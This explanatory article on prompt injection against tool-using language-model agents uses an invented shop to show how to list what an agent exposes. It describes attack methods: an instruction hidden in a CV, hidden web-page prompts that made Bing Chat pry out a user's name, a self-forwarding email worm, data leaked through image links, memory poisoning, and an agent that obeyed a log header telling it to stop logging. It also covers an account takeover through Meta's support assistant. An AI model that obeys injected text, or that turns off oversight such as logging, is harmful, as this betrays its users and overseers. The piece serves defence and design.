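# How language models connected to decisions, code and data become a security attack surface

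## What an attack surface is and why text can be an attack

A language model (LLM) is a program that predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it. Alone, it only produces text, so someone who tricks it gets only bad text. Since 2023 companies have connected such models to other software, so that the output can change a customer's account, run a command on a programmer's computer or search a mailbox. A function that the model can call is a tool, and a model that calls tools in a loop until it finishes a task is an agent. CNA's *Singapore authorities warn of privacy, security risks from personal AI agents* reports consumer advice from Singapore's cyber security and technology agencies, which distinguish agents from ordinary chatbots by their ability to act. An agent can manage email, make bookings and use online accounts on its owner's behalf, and a website or a message can trick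 it into doing harm through them.

The *attack surface* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a system's attack surface as the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. A house's attack surface includes the doors, the windows and the letterbox. It also includes the recycling bin at the kerb, because a thief can read a discarded bank statement there without going inside.

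Four other terms recur in discussions of attacks. A permission is authority to do one kind of thing, so a hotel key card that opens room 214 and the gym carries two permissions. Malware is a program written to do harm on the machine where it runs, such as a free game that copies the saved passwords of whoever installs it. A vulnerability is a weakness or flaw in software, a system or a process, according to the *Advent Glossary* (2018) from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. An exploit is whatever puts that weakness to use. It can be a piece of code, some data or a sequence of commands, according to *Exploit*, an explainer from the IEEE, the engineers' professional body. If a ticket machine refunds a fare twice when a passenger presses two buttons together, the faulty refund logic is the vulnerability and the two-button press is the exploit.

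A zero-day is a software flaw that its maker does not yet know of or has not yet had time to fix. NIST uses *zero day attack* only for attacks on previously unknown flaws, while a November 2024 NCSC alert also counted recently discovered flaws for which the vendor had no patch ready. Someone who installs every phone update on the day it comes out is still exposed to a zero-day in the messaging app. Zero-days matter a great deal in conventional intrusions. According to the NCSC and its partner agencies, attackers first exploited most of the 15 most routinely exploited vulnerabilities of 2023 as zero-days, compared with less than half in 2022.

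### How predicted text becomes an action

Take an assistant that can read and send its owner's mail. A single request goes through these steps:

1. The developer has written some rules for the assistant, along with a description of each tool: its name, what it does and what details it needs.
2. The owner types a request, say, to find out which of today's messages need an answer.
3. Ordinary software joins the rules, the tool descriptions and the request into one long text, the context, and passes it to the model.
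4. The model predicts what text should come next. Here that is likely to be a call to the mail-reading tool, in a format that the developer has laid down. The surrounding software recognises the format and runs the function.
5. The software adds the messages to the end of the context and runs the model again. The next prediction depends on the rules, the request and whatever the owner's correspondents wrote.

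In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) built a test assistant on this pattern. They described the tools in an opening prompt and asked the model to check whether the request called for any of them. The older of their two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003, needed a prompting method that alternates reasoning with actions. GPT-4 could use the tools with just the descriptions and plain instructions.

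In this arrangement, conventional code, not the model, sends the message when the predicted text has the right form. That code cannot determine which sentence in the context led to the prediction. It could have been one of the developer's rules, the owner's request, or a line in a stranger's email. Untrusted text is text that someone other than the user or developer could have written, and from step 5 onward it is in the same context as everything else. When untrusted text makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's, the attack is called a prompt injection.

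### The comparison with SQL injection

The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A website that looks up customers by name sends its database a query in a language called SQL. If the website's code is carelessly written, it builds the query by pasting whatever the visitor typed into the middle of a command. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, gives the standard example, in which a visitor enters a "name" containing a quotation mark that ends the name early. The database then treats the rest of the entry as a further command, which deletes the whole table of users.

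Databases have a cure, the parameterised query. The developer sends the command with a placeholder in it,

`select * from users where username = ?`

and sends the visitor's entry separately. The database engine then never interprets the entry as an instruction, whatever characters it contains. An attacker who types a deletion command has merely searched for a customer with a very odd name.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (8 December 2025), David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that asks a model to score a CV. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the reader to disregard earlier instructions and approve the application for interview. The tool places the CV after the recruiter's instruction and sends both to the model together.

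| | Parameterised database query | Language model's context |
|---|---|---|
| The developer supplies | A command with a placeholder | An instruction to score the CV |
| The outsider supplies | A customer name | The CV |
| How the two reach the program | Separately | As one sequence of text |
| Effect of a command hidden in the outsider's part | None; the engine looks for a matching name | The model may follow it or may not |
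| What enforces the boundary | The database engine | Nothing |

Willison wanted an equivalent of the placeholder for models, in which the instruction and the data would go in separate fields and the model would handle them differently. A reader, Niel Thiart, pointed out that one OpenAI model already took "instruction" and "input" as separate fields, and that injections in the input still worked. By April 2023 Willison had added a note to his post saying that such a scheme looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

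An early experiment shows how loosely a language model can separate commands from the text it is meant to process. In *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, written for the security firm NCC Group, Selvi (2022) tried six wordings of the same injection on a GPT-3 model whose task was to translate English into French. Four of them took over the output. With the other two, the model translated the attacker's sentence into French, as the developer would have wanted. The model thus treated nearly identical sentences as commands in some runs and as text to translate in others, and only its prediction determined which. Selvi added that an injection that fails once may succeed on a later try.

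### The NCSC's diagnosis

David C argues that the database cure works because instructions and data differ in kind in SQL. The engine carries out instructions, while it stores data or uses it in a query, so engineers can enforce the difference. He finds no such distinction inside a language model, because the model only ever predicts the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. He concludes that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection the way developers can mitigate SQL injection.

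Researchers are working on defences that detect injection attempts, train the model to rank instructions above anything in the data that resembles one, or mark for the model which passages are data. Willison argues that they all add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that does not contain one. They make attacks less likely to succeed, and he recommends some of them for that reason, but he tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection. He especially doubts filters that block known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. If another model checks the input, the injected text can manipulate that model too. He reproduces an example by Marco Buono in which the injected text included a sentence addressed to the detector, and the detector reported no injection.

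David C's argument explains well why no one has found a parameterised query for models, but it does not prove that no future design could have one. He hedges accordingly, writing of "current" models and a "good chance". An argument about architecture also cannot establish how often attacks get through a particular product, which has to be measured. In 2022, Selvi drew a more hopeful conclusion from much the same premises. He conceded that natural language is too rich for anyone to guarantee that a filter will hold, but he expected that enough layers of mitigation would make a harmful attack nearly impossible in practice. Someone who shares Selvi's expectation may let a well-filtered model act freely, while David C would have the owner plan for the filter to fail and suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

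Opinion in 2026 has stayed closer to David C.'s view. In June Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used rankings of software risks, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). By August the NCSC was urging sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls for agents (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). Five specialists interviewed in October for Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA* agreed that no model is infallible, though all five work for companies that sell security products.

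According to David C, attackers have used SQL injection for nearly thirty years, and the attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL but few had protected themselves. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the organisations that lost data in that period. Better defaults eventually made the attack rare. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as firms build generative AI into most of their applications, and this time there may be no equivalent fix.

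### The confused deputy

David C proposes that developers stop thinking of prompt injection as a kind of code injection and regard the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase adapts an idea from *The Confused Deputy* (1988), in which the operating-system designer Norm Hardy described an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

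Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on which language features people used. It stored them in a file in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let the debugging output replace the billing records.

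The customer had no authority over the billing file and brought no malicious program. Hardy insists that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the operators added the permission. The compiler then had authority from both the customer who ran it and the operators, and it could not specify which authority it was using for a given write. It was a confused deputy, a program with more authority than the attacker who tricks it into using that authority on the attacker's behalf.

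Tymshare first patched the problem with a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities. Some applications soon needed more than two, and the rules grew more complicated. Hardy preferred to use capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use only that capability to write the debugging output. A customer without access to the billing records could not give the compiler a capability for them.

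A model with tools is in much the same position as the compiler, but with more parties involved. It works under the developer's rules and on the user's request, reads text from strangers, and makes tool calls with the user's or the developer's permissions. However, the fix for the compiler doesn't work for a model. The compiler wrote its statistics and its debugging output at different, known places in its code, so a programmer could attach the right capability to each. A model produces every tool call by the same process of prediction from the whole context, so no line of code exists where a programmer could record whether a call is for the user or a stranger. For this reason, David C holds that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy but not this one. He measures the possible damage by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools.

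Adrien Merveille of the security firm Check Point described to Clubic a case much like Hardy's. A company was using agents to search its security logs for signs of attack. Every web request carries headers, and some header fields accept free text. Attackers used one of these fields to insert an instruction to stop logging traffic from their address for ten minutes. The agent treated the entry as an order and stopped, and a later message contained an instruction to resume. Clubic gives only Merveille's account and does not name the company. If his account is accurate, the agent had permission to change what the system recorded, although its job was to read the records.

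### From the chat box to the document

The discovery of prompt injection was at first private. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) dates the company's first report to OpenAI to 3 May 2022. The report concerned a GPT-3 model doing classification tasks, and OpenAI confirmed receipt within half an hour. Selvi says Jon Cefalu reported it. Ten days later, a social-media user called @himbodhisattva asked whether services built on GPT-3 were open to an equivalent of SQL injection, and used the words "prompt-injection attack". Willison is often credited with the term, but he has since credited that post.

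The public learned of the problem on 11 September 2022, when Riley Goodside posted an example in which a line in the text to be translated overrode the translation prompt, and the model printed a taunt instead of a French sentence. Goodside then added a warning to the developer's part of the prompt that the text might contain tricks and that the model must not follow them, but the model printed the taunt again. The next day, Willison argued that the example mattered because developers were already building products by joining their own instructions to text from users. Preamble published its account ten days later.

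Meanwhile, on 15 September, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that replied to any post about remote work. People soon got it to make absurd threats and disclose its own instructions, but the damage was limited to embarrassment. Selvi saw that more would be at stake once software acted on a model's answer, and gave the example of a hate-speech filter that a post could pass by telling the model to answer "no".

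In all these cases the attacker typed or posted directly to the model. Willison had defended himself against other people's input before, but he wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022) that he had no reliable way to stop prompt injection. Greshake and colleagues then showed that an attacker doesn't have to address the model directly. In an indirect prompt injection, the victim is the user who asks the question, and the attacker puts instructions in material that the model will read while working for that user, such as a web page, an email or the comments in a code library.

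They tried the idea on three kinds of system. One was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which then ran on GPT-4 and could read the page open in the Edge browser. The researchers hid instructions in web pages stored on their own computers and opened the assistant beside them. In one session, the hidden instructions were to get the user's real name without raising suspicion, with no explanation of how to do it. A researcher playing a journalist asked about the weather. The assistant then asked about his plans, his work and whether he wrote under a pen name, and later urged him to follow a link that contained the name. Other pages made it promote a fake gift card, avoid *The New York Times* as a source or deny that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. Bing Chat normally ended a session when a user typed a known attack on its rules, but it did not do so when similar text came from a web page.

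The test assistant's tools were mock ones, so the researchers could try further attacks without harming anyone. When the assistant had access to email and an address book, it read a message containing an injection and forwarded the injection to the owner's contacts. When it had web access, it fetched new instructions from a server standing in for the attacker's. When it had long-term memory, it saved part of the injection as a note. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to recall the last conversation, and retrieving the note compromised it again.

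GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, was harder to steer. Instructions in the comments of an imported package could affect Copilot's suggestions in small examples, but the effect was considerably weaker in larger applications. The researchers left open whether the attack was practical.

These results show that the attacks were possible in 2023, but not how often they would succeed. Greshake and colleagues report no success rates because they found an interactive conversation hard to score. They say that many of their injections worked on the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes. They planted nothing on public sites, and they reported the problem to OpenAI and Microsoft. The models they used are now several generations old, so their lasting contribution is showing that an outsider with no account on a system or connection to it can still put text in front of its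 model.

People have since tried this outside the laboratory. Smith (2026), in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*, describes lawyers in Brazil who put an instruction in a petition telling the court's AI system to contest the document only superficially. The system flagged the line and blocked it. In Connecticut, a man representing himself hid white text in his filings that told any AI reviewer to side with him. He lost his electronic filing privileges, and the court said it did not use AI to review filings. Neither attempt is known to have influenced a model, but neither required more skill than typing a sentence into a document.

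### Two claims to examine

Some people conclude from this record that connecting a model to decisions, code and data widens the attack surface. In NIST's terms, each document the model reads would give an attacker a new place to get in, each tool a new way to cause an effect, and each private record something new to take. How much a connection adds depends on who can write the text the model reads, what the tool can do, and what safeguards lie between them.

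The other claim is that an attacker may need neither malware nor a zero-day. Hardy's customer needed neither, and the candidate with the doctored CV would not either. But the claim depends partly on definitions. Under IEEE's definition, an injected sentence can itself be an exploit, because an exploit can consist of data. Greshake and colleagues go further and call their self-forwarding email a worm, a kind of malware that runs on the model instead of the computer's processor. Some attacks on connected models may also rely on an ordinary, unpatched software flaw, which would count against the claim.

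## How to list what a connected model exposes

How much a connection adds to the attack surface depends on details that the system's owner can write down. The job needs no special software and goes in this order:

1. List every source that the model reads and an outsider can write to, such as incoming mail or public web pages.
2. List every private store that the model can read, such as customer records, mailboxes or source code.
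3. List every action that the model can take through its tools.
4. List every channel by which data can leave, including those that nobody set up for sending data.
5. Trace which sources can reach which actions, and which sources can reach both a private store and a channel out.

The lists should record what the tools permit, regardless of what the developer intended. If the mail tool accepts any address, the entry is "send mail to anyone", even if the developer only wants the assistant to answer customers.

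For the third list, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) counts accessing files, running commands, communicating over a network and updating stored state as actions. Saving a note for later is therefore an action, even though it changes nothing outside the system.

The fourth list, of ways data can leave, is usually longer than it first looks. Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that a tool can carry data out if it can make a web request, load an image or show the user a link to click. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), originally an internal guide for engineers at Liberis, explains how an image can do this. Private data can be added to the end of the image's address, and the server that receives the request can log the whole address. Comments on an issue tracker are another channel if the public can read them.

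Tracing starts from the assumption that the context has no internal boundary, so text from any source can influence calls to any tool available while that text is in the context, unless conventional code blocks the call. *APEX* (2026) proposes a defence for agents that registers each tool. The register records the form of the tool's inputs and outputs, whether the model sees what it returns, whether it changes anything outside the system, and which of its texts could contain an outsider's words. An inventory could use the same fields as columns.

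### Sources that people forget

Most people remember to list web pages and emails but are less likely to think of file names. When a tool lists the contents of a folder, the file names go into the model's context, and a name can be a whole sentence. Someone who can upload a file to a shared folder can therefore get text into the context even if the model never opens the file. In many calendar systems, anyone who knows a user's address can do the same by sending an invitation, because an assistant that looks up tomorrow's meetings will read the title and notes the sender wrote.

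Tool descriptions are in the model's context before the user types anything. Many agents get their tools from MCP servers, programs that offer tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol. The people who run a server write its tool descriptions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a malicious server whose tool descriptions contain hidden instructions to leak data. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) compares such a tool to a malicious driver (a driver is a program that connects an operating system to a device).

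An agent that has read a hostile web page can pass the page's instructions to other agents through its output, even though that output looks internal. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports a 31% success rate for injections sent from one agent to another.

Owners should also list what the model receives, which can be more than a person sees. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a comment in a web page's code, which the browser doesn't display but an agent receives when it fetches the page.

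### An example: an online shop's assistant

The following shop is invented. Its assistant answers customers, watches the reviews and checks stock on suppliers' websites.

| List | Entries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Sources an outsider can write to | Customer mail, reviews, supplier pages | 3 |
| Private stores | Orders, staff mailbox | 2 |
| Actions | Send mail, refund an order, change the address on an account, open a link | 4 |
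| Channels out | Mail, links | 2 |

Mail and links are in the table twice because each is both an action and a channel. Every source can reach every action, so there are 3 × 4 = 12 paths from outside text to an action, such as from a review to a refund. Data theft needs a source, a store and a channel, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 paths. For example, a supplier's page could make the assistant read the orders and open a link whose address contains them.

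Suppose the shop adds a fourth source, such as a delivery firm's tracking pages. There are then 4 × 4 = 16 paths to an action and 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 paths to theft. If the shop instead keeps its three sources but lets the assistant reply publicly to reviews, it adds both an action and a channel. There are then 3 × 5 = 15 paths to an action and 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 paths to theft.

These counts help an owner see what a change adds, but they don't measure risk. They depend on how finely someone divides the lists. An owner who enters the body of a customer's email and its attachments as two sources gets 16 and 16 without changing the system. The paths also differ in who can use them and how much harm they can do. Anyone can email the shop, but only a supplier, or someone who has broken into the supplier's site, can edit a supplier page. A refund to the original card, capped at the price paid, is worth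 less to a thief than a new delivery address on an account with a saved card. Removing the link tool would halve the theft paths but leave the refunds as exposed as before.

Success rates also vary between paths. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured them on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents with tools, with no defence in place. In tasks with four rounds of tool calls, injections succeeded 60.53% of the time when they arrived in the first round, 15.38% in the second, 5.88% in the third and 0% in the fourth. In three-round tasks, the rates for the first two rounds were much closer, at 40.26% and 35.00%. The groups probably contain different tasks, so timing may not explain the whole gap, but counting the paths would give them all equal weight.

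The count can also miss attacks that combine more than one source. Chang and colleagues describe a coding agent that reads two pages by the same attacker. The first page makes the agent serve the user's files on a local web server, and the second makes it open that server to the internet. A filter that checks each page separately may flag neither.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison offers a quicker check for data theft, which is whether one agent has all three parts of what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. In the shop's table, the number of theft paths is the product of the counts of these three things, so it is zero only if one of the counts is zero.

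Willison names 17 cases of this weakness in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others, beginning with ChatGPT in April 2023. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave rather than by making the model ignore the injected text. He warns that no vendor can do this for people who combine tools themselves.

*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) calls an agent with all three properties "unconditionally exploitable". Willison makes the weaker claim that there is a "very good chance" that a model will obey an injected instruction, since models do not behave the same way every time. The trifecta shows that theft is possible, but an owner still has to find out how often it would work.

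### Harmless tools that become dangerous together

A single tool can supply all three parts of the trifecta. GitHub's official MCP server could read issues that anyone had filed on a public project, read private code repositories and publish proposed changes to code. More often the parts come from separate tools that look harmless on their own. In the shop, one tool looks up orders and another opens links. Neither can leak an order by itself, but a model with both can copy order details into a link and open it.

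*Agentic AI and Security* describes a demonstration attack using two common office products. A company had connected Zendesk, where the public can send support requests, to Jira, where staff track their work, so that every request automatically became a Jira ticket. An employee used a language model to browse the tickets. One ticket contained an attacker's instructions to look for text in the format of a login token and post it in a comment on the ticket, where the public could read it. Copying requests into Jira, reading tickets and commenting on them are ordinary office functions.

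Access controls may not detect such a combination. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026), which concerns agents on shared supercomputers, describes a user who belongs to two projects and asks an agent to find out why a job failed in one of them. If a poisoned log makes the agent read the other project's files, the system records only permitted activity by that user. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions an agent is authorized to take.

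An owner who approves each tool separately will therefore miss part of the exposure. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more. Some proposed controls apply to pairs. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* gives an example policy that prevents an agent that can read the database from also sending external mail or making web requests. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes barring chosen pairs of actions within one session and extends this to longer sequences.

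### The Agents Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only data theft. Willison (2025) acknowledged this in *New prompt injection papers*, writing that prompt injection against agents with tools carries "even nastier risks". If instructions in a review make the shop's assistant refund an order, the attacker gets money without any private data leaking.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers such cases. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

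- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

A session lasts until the agent starts again with a fresh context. If an agent needs all three properties in one session, a person or another reliable check must approve its actions. Meta illustrates the rule with an imaginary Email-Bot that reads a spam message with instructions to forward the owner's private mail. The developer could remove A by letting the bot read mail only from trusted senders, or remove B by running it in a test environment without real data. The developer could also remove C by letting the bot write only to trusted recipients or by having the owner approve each draft.

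Willison welcomed the rule but soon objected that its diagram labelled the combination of A and C "safe". An agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even without access to anything private. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter, such as those in a sandbox. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

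The result therefore depends heavily on what an owner counts as sensitive. A smaller shop assistant might read reviews and issue refunds but be unable to see the orders or the mailbox. An owner who takes B to mean only private data would find just A and C, and let the assistant run without supervision. On Ayzenberg's reading, the refund system is itself sensitive, so the assistant has all three properties.

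Meta concedes that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it. It also says the rule does not replace least privilege, the practice of giving a program only the permissions its present task needs. Chang and colleagues note that an attacker who works inside the organisation, or who has altered a trusted document, can evade restrictions that apply only to untrusted inputs.

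### Diverting the agent or corrupting its task

In most of the attacks so far, the attacker gives the agent a new task, such as forwarding mail or stopping a log. An attacker can also leave the user's task unchanged and corrupt the data that determines the result.

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, draw a formal line by looking at tools. They write T<sub>u</sub> for the user's task and T<sub>m</sub> for the attacker's malicious one. If F(T) stands for the set of tools that a task requires, their two cases are:

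- Control-flow attack: F(T<sub>m</sub>) is not contained in F(T<sub>u</sub>), so the attacker needs at least one extra tool. A request to summarise emails ends in a money transfer.
- Data-flow attack: F(T<sub>m</sub>) is contained in F(T<sub>u</sub>), so the attacker only has to change the details of calls that the task already requires. A request to summarise a text and publish the summary ends with the attacker's text online.

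Removing unneeded tools prevents the money transfer but not the false publication. It also fails to prevent some attacks that give the agent a new task. Suppose a member of the shop's staff asks the assistant to answer a customer, and the customer's message makes it send the staff's mail to a stranger. That is a different task, but it uses only the tools for reading and sending mail, which the assistant needs to answer the customer.

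Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, draw the line by authority instead. They define task tampering as planted text meant to cause a harmful change in a decision that is part of the current task. In their example, a buyer reports a damaged item, and the user asks the agent to settle the dispute using the platform's order record for the amount. The record allows a refund of $899.99, but the buyer claims $1,074.99 in the evidence. The agent is supposed to read that evidence and issue a refund, so neither the source nor the tool is out of place.

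Their definition has three conditions. First, the attacker controls text that the agent meets while doing the user's task, and writes it using only made-up claims or information available to someone in that role. Second, the user's request either settles the decision or names the record or procedure that settles it, and the attacker wants a different result. Third, accepting the text would cause a harm the researchers had specified beforehand. The wording doesn't matter, so a buyer could order the agent to pay more, invent a policy that adds $175 for repairs, or claim that the displayed amount leaves out a repair allowance. If the user had asked only for the buyer's stated reason for the refund, a lie about the damage would be misinformation, not prompt injection, because the buyer is the proper source for that answer.

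Zhang and colleagues tested five models on 90 such cases. Without a defence, 17.0% of attacks succeeded. A defence that restricts which tools the agent may call, and with what values, lowered the rate only to 15.4%. With another defence, which detects and removes injected text, 2.4% of attacks succeeded when the text named the attacker's goal outright, 9.5% when it misinterpreted something the agent had observed, and 12.1% when it misstated the current situation. The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1, which newer models have since overtaken, so the differences between kinds of attack probably matter more than the rates themselves. Each test also used a task that led the agent to the targeted decision, which a real attacker could not count on. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) adds that a model can mistake an outsider's data for another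 part of its context.

Human approval, which the Rule of Two relies on, is weaker against this kind of attack. The approver sees a plausible amount for a refund that the shop does owe, and has to open the order record to notice the extra $175. An inventory should therefore list, beside each action, where each detail may come from: the amount from the order record, the card from the account, and the reason from the customer.

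Some harm falls outside both definitions. *APEX* describes a user who authorises an agent to answer an email using the contents of its thread, part of which an attacker has written. In a similar case, which He and colleagues exclude, the user tells the agent to complete a to-do list that a stranger can edit. The user has handed the decision to the attacker, so comparing the agent's actions with the user's request will not reveal anything wrong.

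### Memory and attacks that outlast a session

The context only grows within a session. Wen and colleagues write this as c<sub>k</sub> = c<sub>k−1</sub> ⊕ τ<sub>k</sub>, where ⊕ appends round k to the context so far. An instruction that arrives in round 1 is part of the input to every later prediction, and each prediction gives the attacker another chance to get the model to follow it.

Starting a new session normally clears an attacker's text, but an agent that saves notes can load it again, as the test assistant built by Greshake and colleagues did in 2023. *ASTELD* (2026) describes the same weakness in OpenClaw, an agent that runs on its owner's device and keeps its memory in text files. An attacker who gets the agent to change those files can make the malicious behaviour continue after a restart.

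The agent may also come to trust the note after saving it. Chang and colleagues discuss a memory-poisoning attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a user's documents. A defence can track which text came from an untrusted document and limit what that text can influence. But once a malicious rule is in memory, it may return to the context as trusted guidance, so the owner also has to control what the agent writes to memory and how it uses old entries.

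Planting an entry in an agent's memory can be easy. Chu's survey cites a 2025 attack, MINJA, that did so through ordinary queries with a 98.2% success rate. That rate covers only the planting, not any later harm. Chu found no benchmark that tested attacks lasting across sessions, so a good score on the usual tests is little evidence that an agent can resist them.

Memory also exposes a gap in the Rule of Two, which counts properties one session at a time. Suppose the shop's assistant reads reviews on Monday, with no access to anything sensitive, and saves a note that contains an attacker's text. On Thursday, it handles orders and sends mail without reading any outside text, but it loads Monday's note. Monday's session has A and C, and Thursday's has B and C, so both pass even though the attacker's text has reached the session that handles orders and mail. The owner can close the gap by treating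 memory as an untrustworthy input, which gives Thursday's session all three properties.

Memory belongs on three lists in the inventory. It is a source because the model can read an outsider's words back from it. Writing to it is an action, and it is a private store if it contains customers' details. Adding a memory to the original shop assistant gives it four sources, five actions and three stores, with the same two channels out. The number of paths to an action rises from 12 to 20 (4 × 5), and the number of paths for theft rises from 12 to 24 (4 × 3 × 2).

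## Checking a model that makes decisions

A model makes a decision when its output takes effect without an independent check. The output might change an account, approve a payment, rank a job candidate or click a button. A check is independent if its facts come from a source other than the model's context. Suppose the online shop's assistant proposes a $40 refund. The model has made a decision if conventional code pays that amount without checking it, but only a suggestion if the code first compares the amount with the order record.

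A model can still make decisions when a person has the final say. For example, a recruiter who receives 500 applications may have a model rank them and then read only the top 20. In that case, the model has rejected the other 480 on its own.

### The Instagram takeovers

In March 2026 Meta began rolling out an AI support assistant on Facebook and Instagram. Meta (2026) listed password resets and changes to profile settings among the tasks the assistant could do by itself, on Facebook at first and later on Instagram. Meta's *Customer support* page also lists changing contact information and helping people regain access to an account. Meta had started to offer the assistant to people who could not log in, first in selected cases in the United States and Canada. The assistant therefore had to accept requests from people who had not proved their identity by logging in, and some other check was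 needed to distinguish an account's owner from someone trying to steal it.

404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* was the first report that this check had failed. It drew on videos and screenshots that hackers were sharing on Telegram. In outline, a takeover went like this:

1. The attacker told the assistant to use a new email address for someone else's account.
2. The system sent a confirmation code to the new address, and the attacker repeated the code to the assistant.
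3. The attacker received a password reset link, chose a new password and logged in.

The code proved only that the attackers could read their own mail. SecurityWeek reported that attackers also disguised their location to appear near the owner and answered some selfie requests with altered photos of the owner.

The stolen accounts included those of Sephora and the US Space Force's chief master sergeant, John Bentivegna, as well as the dormant Obama White House account. According to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, someone posted AI-generated images from the White House account, and hackers advertised stolen account names for sale. 404 Media reported that owners said they had no way to reach a human for help.

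*Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026), citing a filing with Maine's attorney general, reports that the takeovers began around 17 April and that Meta notified at least 20,225 people. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, dates the company's discovery of them to 31 May, 44 days after they began. Attacks reportedly continued in early June, after Meta had announced a fix.

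SecurityWeek pointed out that 20,225 may overstate the number of victims. Meta counted people whose password the tool had reset, who did not use two-factor authentication (a login that requires a second proof, such as a code sent to a phone), and whose account an outsider had probably entered. Some of those "outsiders" may have been owners recovering their own accounts. But the count excludes anyone whose password an attacker reset but whose second factor blocked the login. It therefore does not measure how often the system sent a reset link to the wrong person.

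Reports conflict on whether two-factor authentication kept attackers out. SecurityWeek's early article claimed that the attack got past it. Meta wrote in the notice that an attacker who had reset a password could log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. *Hackers Used Meta's AI Support Bot to Seize Instagram Accounts* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reports that the hackers who released a video of the method said it failed on every account with multi-factor authentication. They had no reason to protect Meta's reputation, so the notice is probably right. An owner with a second factor could still have found the password changed, which may explain the early claim.

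Meta switched off the tool on the day it discovered the attacks and cancelled the reset links the tool had generated. It made the owners of affected accounts authenticate again and choose new passwords. It also promised to fix the address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

### Was the model tricked or was a check missing?

SecurityWeek called the flaw a classic confused deputy, because the assistant used its access to the account systems on behalf of people with no right to the accounts. The CyberSec Guru called it the same thing, according to The Decoder. Aiden Sinnott, a researcher at the security firm Sophos, described the attack as a form of prompt injection, according to Arthur, a company that sells AI monitoring. Willison (2026) thought that it "hardly even qualifies" as prompt injection, and blamed Meta for letting a support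 bot complete the whole recovery process.

In its notice, Meta wrote that the tool "functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in a separate code path for the system's failure to compare the requested email address with the one on the account.

Sinnott's label doesn't fit the case well. The attacker was the user, hid nothing and asked for a password reset, which Meta had built the tool to provide. The request would count as an injection if Meta had instructed the model to refuse unfamiliar addresses and the attacker had got it to ignore that instruction. The notice mentions no such instruction.

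The confused deputy label is compatible with Meta's explanation. Like Hardy's compiler, Meta's assistant could have worked as designed and still used the company's authority over an account for a thief.

The explanations lead to different repairs and different tests. If the model was too easy to persuade, Meta would train or instruct it to be more cautious, and attackers would try new wording. An assessor would test it with many versions of the request. If the system failed to compare the address it was given with the one on the account, ordinary code can add that check, which works however the request is worded. An assessor would call the recovery function directly with an address that does not belong to the account and see whether it sends a link. On Meta's explanation, a plain web form connected to the same code would have had the same vulnerability.

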